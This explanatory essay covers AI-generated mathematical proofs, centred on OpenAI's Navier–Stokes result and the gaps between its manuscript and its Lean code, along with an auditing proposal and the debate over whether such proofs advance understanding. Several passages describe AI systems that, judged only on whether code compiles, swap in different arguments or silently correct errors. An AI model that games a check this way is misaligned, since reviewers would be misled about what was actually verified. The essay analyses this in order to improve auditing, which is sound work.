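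A reader who wants to know only whether the theorem is true can ignore most of this material. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* lists two main results in its description of the Lean code. The first is that, for any positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The second is a similar statement for a fluid whose motion repeats in space. Lean can check everything except whether its definitions of terms such as "smooth" and "solution" match those in the Clay Institute's problem, which experts need to confirm, along with which axioms the proof uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

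Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on related problems and also relied on Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that they released three results with Lean-verified proofs on the same day but held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's manuscript with its Lean code and found that they differ. One difference is in Lemma 8.6, about functions on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. For a function F with an average of zero, the lemma considers another function, N⁻¹F, whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. It then limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be:

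Manuscript: ‖N⁻¹F‖_m ≤ C_m × ‖F‖_(m+4)

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖_m ≤ K_m × ‖F‖_(m+5)

Here ‖F‖_r is the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, and the constants C_m and K_m don't depend on F. The manuscript's bound uses m + 4 derivatives of F to control m derivatives of N⁻¹F, while the Lean bound uses m + 5 and is therefore weaker.

The extra derivative comes from a small change in the argument. Both versions split F into waves of different frequencies k. Going from F to N⁻¹F can magnify a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives magnifies it by about |k|^m. If F has m + 4 derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). The contribution of each wave is then at most about

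|k|^m × |k| × 1/|k|^(m+4) = 1/|k|³

The number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like 1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + …, which is finite, and the manuscript's stronger bound therefore seems correct. The Lean code doesn't establish that bound, because its proof works with 1/|k|⁴ instead and so needs one more derivative. The functions in the lemma have derivatives of every order, so the difference would matter only if a later step depended on the exact number of derivatives.

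The other difference they describe in detail is larger. Part of the manuscript shows that two solutions with the same starting conditions and force must be identical. In doing so, it bounds a quantity involving the difference between the two pressures, within a region whose size depends on R. B measures the size of the difference between the two velocities, and A measures how sharply that difference varies from place to place. C is a constant that does not depend on R.

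Manuscript: (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]

Lean: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree, since dividing R^(−3/4) by R gives R^(−7/4), but the Lean bound also depends on A. The manuscript has an upper limit on B in terms of A, but that doesn't help remove A from the Lean bound. The manuscript also uses a theorem from the literature at this point, while the Lean proof uses more elementary facts, perhaps because they were easier to formalise. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the manuscript allows for exceptional moments.

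Bastounis and colleagues found these differences with help from GPT-6 Astra. They told it they suspected a mistranslation, and it pointed out each one in about three minutes. Confirming the differences by hand took them much longer.

### What the critics claim

Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem to be correct, and they don't claim to have found a mistake in the manuscript. They argue that the Lean proof and the manuscript contain different arguments, so checking one doesn't check the other. They conclude that the manuscript needs the same peer review as any other paper.

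That conclusion seems right, but they overstate it when they write that a correct formal proof gives no evidence about whether the original text is correct. Every sound proof has a true conclusion, so learning that the conclusion is true makes the proof somewhat more likely to be sound. Suppose readers give a manuscript's proof a 50 per cent chance of being sound and its theorem a 70 per cent chance of being true. If a Lean proof then establishes the theorem, the chance that the manuscript's proof is sound rises to 50/70, or about 71 per cent. This is useful evidence, but far weaker than the evidence for the theorem itself.

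OpenAI describes the repository as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" the papers, and doesn't promise a translation of the argument. If "results" means the main theorems, the code can differ in the intermediate steps without contradicting that description. But the bound in Lemma 8.6 is also a result presented in the paper, so readers who take the description literally could reasonably expect to find it in the code.

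When OpenAI announced the proof, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified it and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that few mathematicians believed the proof was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree, on that basis, that the proof was correct. This is good reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't mean that people have finished checking the 166 pages.

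### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They begin with a passage that could appear in a textbook. Its author gives an equation with whole-number coefficients, involving n and several unknowns, and defines s as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(s + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

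The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if s exists. Suppose the equation is x + y − n = 0. Every n has the solution x = n, y = 0, so s, the smallest n without a solution, doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes s equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. Everything the code proves is true, but about a number that the author never successfully defined.

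A faithful translator would have to find out whether s exists. This is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. Suppose the translator could get correct answers to every halting question. It could then take n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and check for each n whether a search for solutions would ever stop. It would eventually find an n with no solution if there were one, but if every n had a solution, it would go on checking for ever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method of using those answers always works either, at least for equations with nine or more unknowns besides n. They can also make the question harder without limit by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of s.

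So no translator can handle every text, always give an answer and never be wrong, but one that sometimes answered "undecided" could still be trustworthy. The result doesn't show that any particular text is impossible to translate, and people have no known method for settling all these equations either. Authors usually prove that something exists before they use it, and a translator can then translate that proof.

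People can see the differences in the Navier–Stokes proof by reading both versions closely. The theorem doesn't explain these differences, but Bastounis and colleagues have a simpler explanation. If the only test is whether the code compiles, the AI system keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof of the statement then counts as a success, whether or not it follows the text, and if the text contains a mistake, only a different proof can succeed.

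### Auditing a translation

Eigner and colleagues propose an audit for finding such differences. They distinguish the author's claim, the code someone runs, and the verdict the software returns. When Lean accepts a proof, its verdict on the code is reliable. The audit checks whether the code matches the claim.

Before anyone runs the software, a person lists the claims and states what would count as success. The list is then final, so that nobody can quietly swap a hard claim for an easier one. The auditor may be an AI model. It sees the list, the source text and the finished code, but not the code writer's reasoning. It extracts the claims from the text again and matches them to the code that checks them. It looks for warning signs such as "sorry", extra axioms and default values like the 0 for an empty set. It then translates each piece of code back into plain language as literally as it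 can.

The auditor also changes one assumption at a time and reruns the check. For example, x³ − x² − x + 1 equals −9 at x = −2, so the claim about this expression fails without the condition x ≥ −1. If the check still passed without that condition, the code could not be testing the intended claim. Finally, the auditor compares its own list of what the code checks with the one made earlier, records every difference, and proposes one of five verdicts for each claim. The table gives examples of these verdicts, using cases from this section.

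| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The audit found no difference | A Lean proof that follows a correct text step by step |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The claim about x³ − x² − x + 1 |
| Statement changed | The code establishes something else | The bound in Lemma 8.6, with m + 5 for m + 4 |
| Undecided | Nobody can establish whether the code matches | The remark about r, if nobody knows whether s exists |
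| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | The false factorisation, translated as written |

A person still reviews how the software interpreted any ambiguous claims and, after the audit, decides what to do about each difference and whether to accept the verdicts. In a small trial, Eigner and colleagues used the claim that the largest value of xe^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788…, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Their system tested both readings in Lean, which refuted the exact one and proved the rounded one, but only the claim's author can say which was meant.

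Eigner and colleagues warn that two AI systems that agree on a translation may have misread the claim in the same way. They even say that such agreement is no evidence that a translation is faithful. That is probably too strong, but the evidence is certainly weak if the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

The same concern applies to their method. In their trial, one AI model wrote both the code for all the tools and the plain-language versions of that code. The trial covered only two short claims, and they did not audit either one, so they have no figures for how many mismatches the audit would catch or how long it would take. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof would make a good test, since people have already confirmed some of them by hand.

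### Seven hundred manuscripts

This kind of audit is slow, and the amount of material to check is growing quickly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and computer science, with Lean proofs of each. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reports that the company also published a model's reconstruction of how each proof was developed. OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, although its system had generated the arguments.

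On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI removed three of them on 7 October after someone found a sign error in a proof, which left the 719 that Eigner and colleagues give. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

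The number of results is smaller than either figure, because OpenAI groups the manuscripts into 372 "families", each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean formalisations, or about 156 if each family has one main result. OpenAI says some of the others "could have issues", and plans to add more formalisations.

The sign error shows how formalisation can help with the remaining 58 per cent. A faithful translation of the faulty proof would not have compiled. But an AI system trying only to make the proof compile might have corrected the sign without comment, as the chatbot corrected the factorisation. Lean would then have verified the theorem, but the manuscript would still contain the error.

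Formalising everything would take a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the proof of the unit-distance result takes up 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem the proof uses, which nobody had yet formalised. AI models can now write that much code in days, but an expert still has to compare the formal statements with the original text.

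OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to produce these results. The failed attempts affect how much to trust a proof that nobody has formalised, but not one that Lean has checked. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model solved 300 of the problems and wrote a wrong proof for each of the rest, and that a review before publication passed every correct proof and caught 98 per cent of the wrong ones. The review would still pass 74 wrong proofs, so about one in five of the published proofs would be wrong.

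The release includes claims about famous problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims, and that the advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. This group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power but not the prompts. The prompts would help people judge what the model can do without guidance, but not whether a particular proof is valid.

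### A correct proof that teaches little

Many mathematicians who accept the Navier–Stokes theorem are disappointed with the proof. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano complained that the manuscript doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas fit together. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster called it terribly written, though he admitted that he and Alpöge had rushed out their own papers and hadn't written them well either.

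Checking a proof with Lean can also help people understand it. When people formalised Scholze's theorem in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, he learned why his proof needed a detour that had puzzled him. But they were working through the argument with him. In the Navier–Stokes case, an AI model did the formalising in 17 hours, and nobody had to understand the argument for the code to compile.

In a statement published on 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners called solving problems a "tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding, and warned that producing true-or-false answers in bulk could work against that goal. Companies that release results can reply that an answer is useful even before anyone understands it, because mathematicians who know that a theorem is true can stop looking for counterexamples and look for a better proof. OpenAI has said that it will pay for workshops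 on understanding major results produced by AI.

The medallists' view has a well-known precedent in William Thurston's essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). Thurston, also a Fields medallist, argued that mathematicians' purpose is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. In his view, people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and they couldn't learn that from the calculation.

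He also described a mistake of his own. As a young man he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years most people had left the subject, partly because they expected him to solve its remaining problems. He had thought other mathematicians wanted answers, but came to believe they wanted to understand the subject for themselves. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas and helping others use them, though this meant he proved fewer theorems himself.

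Buckmaster hopes for something similar from Navier–Stokes. He told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably give mathematicians new tools for understanding complicated fluid flows, and NPR adds that these could lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. Knowing only that a solution can blow up doesn't provide those tools. If the proof contains them, someone still has to find them in its 166 pages and explain them.
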